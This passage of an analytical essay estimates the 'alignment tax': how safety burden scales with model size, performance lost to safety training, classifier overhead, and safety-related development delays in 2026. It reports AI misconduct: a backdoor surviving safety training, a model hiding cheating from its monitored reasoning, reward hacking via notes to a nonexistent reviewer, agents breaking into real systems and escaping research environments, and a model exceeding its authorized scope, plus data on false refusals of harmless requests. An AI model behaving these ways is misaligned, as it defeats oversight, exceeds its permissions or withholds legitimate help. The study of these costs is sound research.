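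An exponent of −0.05 means the total computing power needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size. A model ten times larger needed about a tenth as many examples, but each example took ten times as much computing power. The largest model also had less to correct, since it chose false answers only 12% of the time before any correction, compared with 53% for the smallest. When Canale instead measured the computing power needed to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the result became undetermined.

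For sycophancy, the extra effort needed at 72 billion parameters came from a single run. Two more runs at that size didn't show it, and including them gives an exponent of 0.83, which is still undetermined. Before correction, larger models agreed with users more often, rising from 61% of the time to 96%, but the effort needed to correct this didn't clearly grow faster than model size. A problem can therefore get worse with scale without taking a larger share of effort.

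The backdoor is the most worrying result. When the defender knew the secret phrase, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size, but when the defender didn't know it, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. With so few successes, Canale couldn't estimate an exponent. He also put the backdoor in a part of the model that the safety training couldn't change, which may have made it harder to remove than a fault that arises naturally.

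He repeated the truthfulness and disposition tests on a newer family, Qwen3, with up to 14 billion parameters, and in both, safety again took a smaller share of effort as models grew. But the disposition result depended on the smallest model. Without it, the exponent was 0.85, with an interval that extended above 1.

All these figures leave out the work of finding a fault and checking that it is gone. In models of 3 billion parameters or more, testing took 45 to 71% of the computing time. Canale doesn't say which exponents apply to today's leading models, and his studies don't test whether corrections use up capability or accumulate from one model to the next.

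### Why small models can give too low an exponent

A developer can't measure the burden on a model it hasn't built, so it has to extrapolate from smaller ones. The extrapolation will be too low if the total burden is a sum of several problems with different exponents. For example, a small model might need 9 units of work on a problem with an exponent of 0.5 and 1 unit on a problem with an exponent of 1.2.

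| Size relative to the small model | Work on slow-growing problem | Work on fast-growing problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 90 | 251 | 341 |
| 10,000 | 900 | 63,096 | 63,996 |

The exponent is 0.77 between the first two sizes but 1.14 between the second and third. The first two sizes alone would suggest that safety needs a smaller share of effort as models grow. Extrapolating from them predicts a total burden of about 11,600 at the largest size, less than a fifth of the actual burden.

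Canale proves that for any sum of power laws with fixed exponents and no negative terms, the measured exponent rises with size and approaches the largest exponent in the sum. His pilot fits this pattern, with an estimated exponent of about 1 for false answers and risky dispositions at 72 billion parameters, although the uncertainty is large. The argument fails for problems that disappear or level off as models grow, where measurements on small models can overestimate the exponent.

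Undetected problems make the underestimate worse if they grow faster than the known ones. Canale illustrates this with a toy model of four risks. The developer detects three, with exponents of 0.6, 1 and 1.15, but never detects the fourth, deception, which has an exponent of 1.3. Measuring the detected problems on small models gives an exponent of 0.91, although the fastest-growing of these has an exponent of 1.15 and eventually takes up the whole budget. Canale chose these numbers as illustrations, not as estimates.

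The sum of power laws also conflicts with Cotton-Barratt's curve, because if the power laws are fixed, the safety share can fall at first and later rise, but it can't peak and then decline. For the share to decline after a peak, developers have to find methods that lower a or α. Canale's exponents describe the methods he tested, and he says better methods could change them.

### From exponents to leads

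We can now work out how long a lead lasts when the required share changes, using the simple case in which safety work slows the leader in proportion to its share. Suppose the required share is s today and model scale N grows at a continuous rate g. After t years, the share is

s × e^(−(1 − α) × g × t).

The leader loses this fraction of each month's progress. If α is below 1, the losses shrink over time and add up to a finite delay of

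s / ((1 − α) × g).

For example, suppose safety needs 10% of the budget today, α is 0.6 and scale grows fivefold a year, which makes g about 1.61. Safety's share then halves about every 13 months. The leader loses 0.9 months in the first year, 0.5 in the second and 0.2 in the third. Its total loss never exceeds about 1.9 months. At an α of 1, the share stays at 10% and the leader loses 1.2 months every year. At an α of 1.15, the share doubles about every 2.9 years.

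| Burden exponent | Share after 3 years | Total delay | A 4-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.1% | 0.7 months | indefinitely |
| 0.48 | 0.8% | 1.4 months | indefinitely |
| 0.6 | 1.4% | 1.9 months | indefinitely |
| 0.89 | 5.9% | 6.8 months | 5 years |
| 1 | 10% | no limit | 40 months |
| 1.15 | 21% | no limit | 29 months |

So a lead can run out even if safety's share of effort falls. With these numbers, a four-month lead lasts indefinitely only if α is below about 0.81, and the measured exponent for sycophancy is above that. A three-week lead would run out even if α were −0.05, though only just.

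The 10% starting share and the fivefold growth are assumptions for the example, not Canale's measurements. Slower growth makes the delay longer, because the share takes longer to shrink. If scale triples every year, the delay at an α of 0.6 is 2.7 months instead of 1.9.

The table is too pessimistic for a developer whose research inputs keep growing quickly while ideas get harder to find, because the delay caused by a shrinking safety share then eventually fades. But at an α of 1.15, the required share passes 31% after nearly five years, and 31% is the most a four-month lead can support when research effort triples every year.

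The required share can also start rising again after falling for years. Suppose safety initially takes 10% of effort, with 9 percentage points going to problems with an exponent of 0.6 and one point going to a problem with an exponent of 1.15. The required share falls to about 3% in the fourth year, then climbs back to 11% by the end of the tenth. In the simple case, where safety work slows the leader in proportion to its share of effort, a four-month lead runs out early in the eighth year. For the first three years, the delay is almost the same as if every problem had an exponent of 0.6, so a developer that tracked only its own safety effort would have little warning of the later rise.

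## How much performance do safety training and run-time safeguards cost?

Canale's exponents measure how much work it takes to correct a fault in a model, but not how the correction affects the model's other abilities. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can make it worse at mathematics. Filters that run alongside the model use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions.

OpenAI met the first problem with InstructGPT in 2022 and recovered most of the lost performance by mixing pretraining text into the new training. Researchers have since looked for more efficient and more precise ways to do the same.

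### Teaching a reasoning model to refuse

Some of the largest published performance losses come from reasoning models. Developers can make one by training a finished chat model on long worked solutions. This makes the model much better at hard problems but also more willing to answer harmful questions, so the developer has to make it safe a second time. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much performance the model loses in this second round.

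They used s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that other researchers had built from one of Alibaba's Qwen chat models. They trained it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples and compared two kinds of example. In a direct refusal, a harmful question is followed by a short, fixed piece of reasoning and then a refusal. In a reasoned refusal, taken from an existing data set called SafeChain, the model thinks at length about the question before refusing.

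The team tested reasoning on AIME (30 questions from a difficult school mathematics contest), GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). To test safety, they asked 1,000 harmful questions and had another model judge how many of the answers were harmful.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
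| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on direct refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After training on reasoned refusals | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on direct refusals made the model very safe, but it lost more performance than it had gained from reasoning training and did worse than the original chat model on all three tests. Training on reasoned refusals took away a little under a third of the gain but only halved the harmful answers, leaving the model almost twice as harmful as the chat model.

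The average gives the 30 AIME questions as much weight as the 500 in MATH500, and the 10-point drop on AIME after training on reasoned refusals is only three questions, which could be chance. But the drop on MATH500 after training on direct refusals is more than 200 questions, too large to be chance. The training took only 10 minutes on eight chips for direct refusals and 15 for reasoned ones, so nearly the whole tax was what Leike calls a performance tax.

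Huang and colleagues then repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models made from the same chat model, this time using only GPQA to test reasoning.

| Model | GPQA before | GPQA, direct refusals | GPQA, reasoned refusals | Harmful before | Harmful, direct refusals | Harmful, reasoned refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
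| LIMO32B | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

Training on direct refusals lowered each model's score by about 15 points or more. Training on SafeChain's reasoned refusals lowered DeepSeek32B's score by one point but made it only slightly safer. The same training lowered LIMO32B's score by eight points and made it no safer. Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek32B lost so little because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so the examples resembled text that DeepSeek32B already produced.

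Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when a developer does safety training after reasoning training. SafeChain had reported that its data could improve some reasoning scores, but Huang and colleagues saw losses on all three tests.

The harm score is also a crude measure. In Huang and colleagues' illustrative example, the harmful question asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. After training on reasoned refusals, the model still tried to answer but could no longer find the right word.

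### Rewriting the safety examples

If unfamiliar text causes the damage, rewriting the safety examples in the model's own style should reduce it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B. They asked the model to rephrase the reasoning and the answer in each safety example, and kept the original if the new version was too long or commented on the rephrasing instructions. They then trained the model on these examples in the usual way.

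The reasoning score in the table is the average score on four tests, and the safety score is the average share of safe responses on three safety tests.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safety, original data | Safety, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusals | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 (reasons from written policies) | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
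| R1-ACT (assesses harm in fixed steps) | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Before any safety training, the model scored 57.8% on reasoning and 38.3% on safety. Rewriting recovered 30 of the 39 reasoning points lost with direct refusals, but only 3 of the 17 lost with STAR-1. The best result was still 9 points below the starting score. Rewriting also reduced safety somewhat when used with direct refusals, mostly on a test of disguised harmful requests.

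Xie and colleagues also found that the reasoning score fell as they added more of the unmodified safety data, and that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. They infer that the model already recognises harmful requests and that the training mainly activates this knowledge. A developer could then avoid some of the loss by using far fewer examples.

### Protecting other skills during training

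Rehearsal, the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, keeps training the model on its old skills but doesn't stop the safety training from interfering with them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, try to remove the interference. Each training step follows a gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that reduces its errors fastest. If the safety gradient points partly in a direction that also affects general ability, following it can damage that ability.

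Their method first calculates gradients on small samples of general material, such as 200 examples each for helpfulness and truthfulness. It then subtracts from the safety gradient whatever part lies in those directions. With a single general direction u, scaled to length 1, the corrected gradient is

g′ = g − (g · u) × u

where g is the original safety gradient and g · u measures how far it points along u. For example, take a model with only two parameters, a safety gradient of (3, 4) and a general direction of (1, 0). The corrected gradient is (0, 4). A small step along it leaves the error on the general sample unchanged, because to a first approximation the change in that error is the step multiplied by how far it points along u, which is now zero. The step still reduces harmful behaviour, only somewhat less than the uncorrected one would.

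The approximation holds only for small steps and only for the skills in the sample. The general directions also shift as the model changes, so the team recalculated them every 5 to 30 steps.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained two chat models on 10,000 safety examples, using three procedures. The table shows some effects of the longest procedure, which trains the model first on good answers and then on preferences between answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, MMLU tests general knowledge, and StrongReject and WildChat test safety.

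| Model and training | IFEval | MMLU | StrongReject | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, before | 67.3% | 71.1% | 56.6% | 15.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B, ordinary safety training | 43.3% | 69.0% | 99.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B, corrected gradients | 57.7% | 70.0% | 94.5% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 64.3% | 73.5% | 44.8% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary safety training | 51.9% | 72.1% | 95.5% | 65.8% |
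| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected gradients | 64.0% | 70.6% | 97.1% | 63.6% |

On Qwen, the correction restored nearly all of the lost ability to follow instructions without much loss of safety. On Llama, it restored 60% of the lost ability, and the model became less safe than it was after ordinary safety training. General knowledge barely changed in any version.

The study's summary score, which averages percentage changes over ten tests, is easy to misread. When the team trained Qwen only on good answers, the score rose by 33.9% without the correction and by 39.1% with it. About 30 points of the first figure come from WildChat, where the result rose fourfold, from 16% to 64%. The correction's advantage comes mostly from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall on which the model answered 0.8% of questions correctly without the correction and 3.6% with it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues advise readers to rely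 on the individual tests.

The correction lengthened that training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, and mixing in 10,000 general examples instead lengthened it to 4 hours 5 minutes. Both are large relative increases, but a safety stage this short is a tiny part of the cost of developing a model.

### Rewarding safety and reasoning together

A developer can also train safety and reasoning at once. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful requests and ordinary problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. Another model graded each response to a harmful request on whether the reasoning identified the danger, whether any part of the response was harmful, whether the reasoning and the answer agreed, and whether the answer offered something useful instead. The method changed the safety gradient only when it conflicted with the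 reasoning gradient, and then removed only the part that opposed reasoning.

The team tested the method on three small reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The capability score is the average result on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

| Model size (parameters) | Capability before | Capability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9% | 47.4% | 31.0% | 82.7% |
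| 7 billion | 65.5% | 64.8% | 44.0% | 92.8% |
| 14 billion | 73.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 94.3% |

The average score barely changed while safety improved a lot, which is surprising given Huang and colleagues' results. Removing the gradient correction lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500 by only 2.5 points, so the correction explains little of the difference from their results. Most of it probably comes from avoiding stock refusals and training on varied material. The one clear loss among the five tests was on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, where the same model's score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%.

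Sun, Liu and colleagues say the method effectively eliminates the safety tax, but that claim leaves out false refusals. When given harmless requests that sound dangerous, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% and the safer version refused 22.3%. Without extra training on harmless examples, the safer version would have refused 47.7%. Some rival methods did worse, with one refusing almost 65%. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, because the tests consist entirely of requests that sound dangerous. But mathematics tests don't measure the loss to users whose legitimate questions go unanswered.

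### Before and after on large models

Most of these models are far smaller than those the leading companies sell. Sun, Liu and colleagues also applied their method to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, using 1,024 chips. The model's score on MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, while its score on a test of how safe its reasoning is rose from 38% to 73%. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so the MMLU result is little evidence about long reasoning, the ability that suffered most in the small models.

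*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison. It describes how Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London changed the way Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B answers questions on contested political topics. They first edited the model's weights to remove an internal direction that separated value-laden answers from neutral ones, then briefly trained the model on answers that followed a public set of principles. Its score on a measure of the intended values rose by about 75 points out of 100, and its average on 18 capability tests stayed within a point of where it started. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell by 0.8 percentage points.

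That looks like an alignment tax close to zero, but the same team also ran a broader set of tests on the original model and the re-aligned one, named Snowdon.

| Test | Original model | Re-aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 |
| Legal research reports | 87.3 | 78.4 |
| Tax research reports | 78.7 | 70.4 |
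| Legal work by AI agents | 70.6 | 56.3 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Adversarial safety testing (not in the average) | 95.9 | 78.8 |

The overall average rose slightly, while scores for research reports and agent work fell by 8 to 14 points. The model also did much worse on two tests of safety and robustness. A developer that looked only at the averages would miss these losses. The figures come from re-aligning a model's political values, so they may not carry over to ordinary safety training, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests. They do show that correcting one kind of behaviour can make a model less safe in other ways.

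### A narrower range of answers

Test scores usually reflect whether a single answer is right, so they miss a loss of variety. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, measures this loss by asking a model the same question ten times and checking whether all ten answers mean the same thing. All ten matched for 1% of questions with the untuned version of Qwen3-14B, and for 28.5% with the tuned version that users get.

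The effect depends on the model and the training recipe. It was 5.5% for a small Llama model, 1% for a Mistral model and 0.5% for Tulu-3, whose developers used a different mixture of training methods. In a series of models where Liu could compare the stages, it rose from 0% before tuning to 1.5% after training on good answers and 4% after training on preferences. The result also depends heavily on how Liu grouped the answers. On all 790 questions of a truthfulness test, he counted 40% with a single repeated answer by one method and 79% by another. The tuning also covers much more than safety, such as following instructions and holding a conversation, so only part of the narrowing belongs to the alignment tax.

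Liu is mainly concerned with detecting errors. A model that gives different answers to the same question is probably unsure, so a user can check further, but the user gets no such warning when the model gives the same wrong answer ten times. On questions where this happened, comparing repeated answers was no better than chance at identifying mistakes.

A narrower range of answers also weakens best-of-n, which Leike used to convert lost performance into computing power. If a model always gives the same answer, generating ten answers takes ten times as much computing power and recovers none of the lost performance.

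### The computing cost of classifiers

Many developers also run a classifier alongside the finished model to read questions and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic trained its *constitutional classifiers*, introduced in early 2025, using a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. In Anthropic's automated tests, they cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safety training from 86% to 4.4%.

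In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers report that their latest system needs 3.5% as much extra computing power as the previous generation. Anthropic puts the latest system's extra computing power at about 1% of what the model itself uses, which implies that the previous generation needed somewhere between a fifth and a third of what the model uses.

Most of the saving in computing power comes from examining suspicious conversations more closely than others. A small detector checks every conversation by reading the main model's internal activity, which the model produces anyway, so the check needs very little extra computing power. The detector passes anything suspicious to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real Claude traffic that ended on 1 January 2026, it passed on about 5.5% of traffic. If the larger classifier needed a fifth as much computing power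 as the model, running it on only that 5.5% would add 1.1% to the computing power used, compared with 20% for running it on everything.

Google researchers are working on a similar design. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier work in which a low-compute detector backed by a language model caught most of what the language model alone would have caught, using little more compute than the detector by itself.

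We can convert this overhead into the time a developer needs to offset it through better efficiency. If the computing power needed to run a model of given ability falls threefold a year, offsetting an overhead of T takes 12 × ln(1 + T) / ln 3 months. That is two to three months for the earlier classifiers and about three days for the current ones. The threefold rate is the one Cunningham and colleagues use for training efficiency, and we assume that efficiency in running models improves as fast.

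The 1% figure is for a filter that looks for a few kinds of dangerous content in customers' conversations. It isn't comparable to OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% for monitoring its own research, where larger models investigate what agents do over long tasks.

### Harmless requests that get blocked

In the same trial, Anthropic's new system blocked 0.05% of customers' requests. Anthropic reported no statistically significant rise in refusals on ordinary traffic for the earlier version.

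The average is a poor guide for people who work near a forbidden subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the early classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of a set of easier chemistry questions from MMLU and 26% of a graduate-level set from GPQA. Larger classifiers made fewer mistakes at the same level of protection, so Anthropic's researchers think the errors come mostly from the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry, and they expect such errors to become rarer.

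*BioFirewall* (2026), a study of AI tools for screening genetic designs, tested how often three Claude models refused to work with biological sequences.

| Model | Refused dangerous (toxin) sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Claude Opus 4.8 refused almost as many dangerous sequences as Claude Sonnet 5, but less than a fifth as many harmless ones. So a model can be about as cautious as Sonnet 5 with far fewer false refusals. The test doesn't separate refusals that the models learned in training from those that a filter imposed.

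A biologist may find Sonnet 5 useless for this work even if these refusals barely change the overall refusal rate. If one request in a thousand involved such sequences and the model refused 37.6% of them, the overall rate would rise by less than 0.04 percentage points. An AI company's own research rarely involves toxins, so these refusals make the product less valuable but do little to slow development of the next model. A filter for hacking requests could slow it more, because much AI research consists of writing code and working with computer systems.

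### The price of readable reasoning

Classifiers check a model's inputs and outputs. Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which may reveal an intention that the answer doesn't show. OpenAI's researchers use the term "monitorability tax" for what developers give up to keep this reasoning readable.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on coding tasks and wrote about it in its reasoning. When they penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to leave them out and kept cheating. They suggested that developers may have to accept a monitorability tax by not training the reasoning too hard, even if harder training would produce a better model.

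OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, from later in 2025, describes a version of the tax that applies at run time. A smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger model that thinks briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. As with the classifiers, the penalty doesn't grow if this overhead stays a constant percentage. Holding back on training the reasoning is more like giving up live internet access in training, because the loss can grow over time.

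### How far the results apply to leading models

Huang and colleagues' widely quoted figures probably overstate how much performance a careful developer would lose. The team trained its model only on harmful questions, and half of its results come from a single stock refusal pattern. That may have taught the model to think less about everything. The later studies got much smaller losses by including ordinary problems, rewriting the examples or using fewer of them.

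Small models may also behave differently from large ones. Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary safety training lowered the IFEval scores of Qwen2.5 models by 24% at 0.5 billion parameters, 6% at 3 billion and 11% at 7 billion. The loss did not change steadily with size, and even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

Studies also use different starting points. Huang and colleagues compared each safer model with a reasoning model whose safety had already deteriorated, while Sun, Zhang and colleagues started from chat models that Meta and Alibaba had already made fairly safe. The second comparison measures the performance lost to additional safety training and omits any lost to the original safety training. To measure the full tax, a developer would have to finish two versions of the same model with equal care, one with safety training and one without, and publish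 both sets of scores.

The leading companies rarely publish such before-and-after results, and outsiders can't reproduce them. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the company's service, where extra instructions and filters may affect the results. Chen, Parker and colleagues left closed models out of their adversarial tests for this reason. They could make a before-and-after comparison for Qwen3.5 only because its weights are public.

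### Turning a loss into months

Nearly all of these studies measure a level penalty, because they compare one model before and after one round of safety training. The next generation usually starts from new pretraining, so it doesn't inherit the performance loss, but it needs its own safety training.

The loss could accumulate if developers build each model from the last one. Chen, Parker and colleagues expect to start later generations from their own earlier models instead of someone else's. If each six-month generation inherited all earlier losses and added another month of lost progress, the growth tax rate would be one sixth, and a four-month lead would last two years. The loss would also slow progress if researchers used the weakened models to develop the next ones. Testing whether the loss compounds would require developing two lines of models over several generations, one with safety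 training and one without.

On legal work, Snowdon scored 56.3 and the original model scored 70.6, so re-alignment lowered the score by 14.3 points. Chen, Parker and colleagues describe the original as broadly comparable to the best models of November 2025. GLM-5.2, released seven months later in June 2026, scored 84.6, which is 14 points above the original. At that rate of progress, re-alignment set the model back by roughly seven months.

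This estimate assumes that scores rise steadily, that the two models fairly represent the pace, and that the difference isn't due to chance. It also depends on the comparison model. Claude Sonnet 5, also from June, scored 80.9, which makes the setback almost ten months. Later training can reverse such a loss. The team then trained Snowdon into the final Thomson model, which scored 85.7, although much of that training focused on legal work.

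A leader with a four-month lead would therefore fall three or more months behind an untaxed rival on this task, at least until it trained the model further. The overall average rose by 0.6 points, so by that measure the same leader would have lost none of its lead.

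## How much development time do safety measures cost?

Besides lowering test scores, safety measures take time that a developer could otherwise spend making its models more capable. In 2017, before anyone had much data, Yudkowsky estimated that a responsible AI project would by default take at least 50% longer than a reckless one, or two years longer, whichever is less.

### Yudkowsky's estimate

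Yudkowsky compared the serial time of a responsible AI project and a reckless one. Serial time is the time a project can't save by doing more things at once. The responsible project hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of producing an aligned advanced AI. The reckless project cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. Both projects know the same things about making AI capable and have similar computing power.

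Safety measures add 50% or two years to the reckless project's development time, whichever is smaller. If the reckless project takes less than four years, the increase is 50%, so a two-year project takes three years. Beyond four years, the increase stays at two years, so a ten-year project takes twelve. The 50% is therefore a growth penalty, and the two years are a level penalty.

If safety measures make development take 1.5 times as long, the growth tax rate is one third. A four-month lead then lasts a year, and the leader reaches a target first only if the target is less than eight months away at full speed. If the target is more than four years away at full speed, the leader needs a head start of more than two years to reach it first.

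Yudkowsky argued mostly from examples in other fields. He wrote that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding, and that NASA has written almost error-free code at 100 times the cost per line. A surgeon probably needs at least 50% longer to operate on a person than to perform an equally complex operation on a plant when killing a tenth of the plants is acceptable.

Careful projects in these fields build extra parts, test for longer, wait for more people to approve each change, and give up quick methods that a reckless project can use. They also can't know beforehand which part will fail. NASA couldn't have put extra effort only into the O-rings, the seals that failed on the Space Shuttle, because nobody knew they would be the problem. Yudkowsky expected that people would have to approve an AI's every major action, which would limit how fast it could work.

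Some of these examples measure money instead of time. Even if NASA pays 100 times as much per line of code, many programmers can work at once, so the software need not take 100 times as long. Adding people does less to speed up approvals and tests, which can't start until there is something to examine. Yudkowsky also picked fields where safety is known to take a lot of time or money. Error-correcting codes or fire-resistant materials would have given a much lower figure.

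His baseline, a reckless project, is also more extreme than any real competitor, since no large AI company cuts every corner. Suppose the leader takes 50% longer than the reckless project and its rival takes 20% longer. The leader is then 20% slower than the rival, and a four-month lead lasts 20 months instead of the 12 it would last against the reckless project.

The analogies fit best where a system has to work the first time, like a space probe that nobody can repair after launch. AI developers currently release a model every few months and fix the last one's problems. Yudkowsky was writing about AI so capable that there might be no second attempt, so his argument could still hold even if safety work on today's models adds little development time.

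### Leike's figures from InstructGPT

Leike gave the first figures from practice, roughly estimating that InstructGPT took 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost and nine months of work, which later fell to three. If all of the 5 to 20% had been serial time, the growth tax rate would have been 5 to 17%, and a four-month lead would have lasted seven years at the lowest rate and two at the highest.

The figures look worse in calendar time. For a developer that needs six months per generation, three months of alignment work adds 50%, which is Yudkowsky's figure, and nine months adds 150%. But this work delays the next model only if that model has to wait for it. Much of the work also made GPT-3 usable, which a reckless developer with paying customers would have wanted too.

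Neither figure is a safe guide to later models. Leike thought developers would probably spend more on aligning larger models even where they didn't have to, because a more expensive model justifies a larger team. He also expected people to struggle to judge models' answers on very hard tasks. Developers would then need AI to help, and the tools to do that well were still in development.

### The delays of 2026

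In 2026 the two leading American companies began to report how long their safety measures had held them up.

| When | What the company stopped or held back | For how long | What this delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic undid part of a training run for Mythos Preview | 3 days of training | that model |
| February to June | Anthropic held back Mythos | about 4 months | a release |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments | about a month | models in training |
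| After the July incident | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks | mainly releases |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI held its largest planned reinforcement learning run | under 2 months | later versions of Astra |
| August | Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments | several weeks | models in training |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | releases and research |
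| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | no end date | a release |
| November to January | Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model | at least 6 weeks | the next generation |

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that many jobs involving Astra were still waiting for more secure systems and that it was moving safety and alignment work to those systems first.

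OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was slowing Astra's development and release, and released the model on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Assuming OpenAI hadn't planned to release Astra before 7 August, the slowdown delayed it by at most 27 days. The large run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so holding it delayed those versions, not the September release. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

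The September pause affected research more broadly, because OpenAI stopped internal use of its frontier models as well as reinforcement learning until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and a way to reach the internet, which OpenAI says it fixed before restarting. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the offline environments the company now uses for training and testing.

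Researchers worked without their best models for 11 days. If AI makes them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, as in METR's survey, they would have lost roughly 3 to 5.5 days of research had they worked without any AI for that long. The real loss was probably smaller because they could use weaker models, but the training runs still lost 11 days.

In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had described the original Astra as its most aligned model, partly because it stayed within its scope. So at least some of the alignment work didn't carry over from one version to the next. Shelving the release slows research only if the company also has to stop using the model internally or retrain it.

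### Anthropic's freeze, staff moves and holds

Anthropic's delays began before the summer's incidents. In February it noticed that Mythos Preview was reward hacking, or earning rewards in training without doing the task. For example, the model wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier, changed the training environments (the tasks a model practises on) and continued from there, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

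By spring the company was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system for managing them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Training could in principle continue on the old environments during the freeze, so development may have been delayed by less than a month.

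Also in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning, and most had done so by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions these moves alongside the summer's pauses, but Anthropic dates them to before the incidents.

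In July, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. It paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor that can stop a model in real time. By 31 August it had resumed most reinforcement learning, though some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 around the same time, but *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that this model had probably finished training well before the pause. An on-time release is therefore weak evidence about whether a pause has delayed later models.

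The largest delay was to Mythos. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter post, quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic held the model back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead at such times. Holding back a finished model for four months loses customers, but Anthropic could still build on the model during the delay.

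Anthropic continued its other releases in the autumn, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that by 30 November the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Its next pretraining run was on hold until January.

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for that run, and *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody can check when it starts. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the prospectus for the company's stock market listing also mentions a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would have legal consequences.

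### How much a delayed run delays progress

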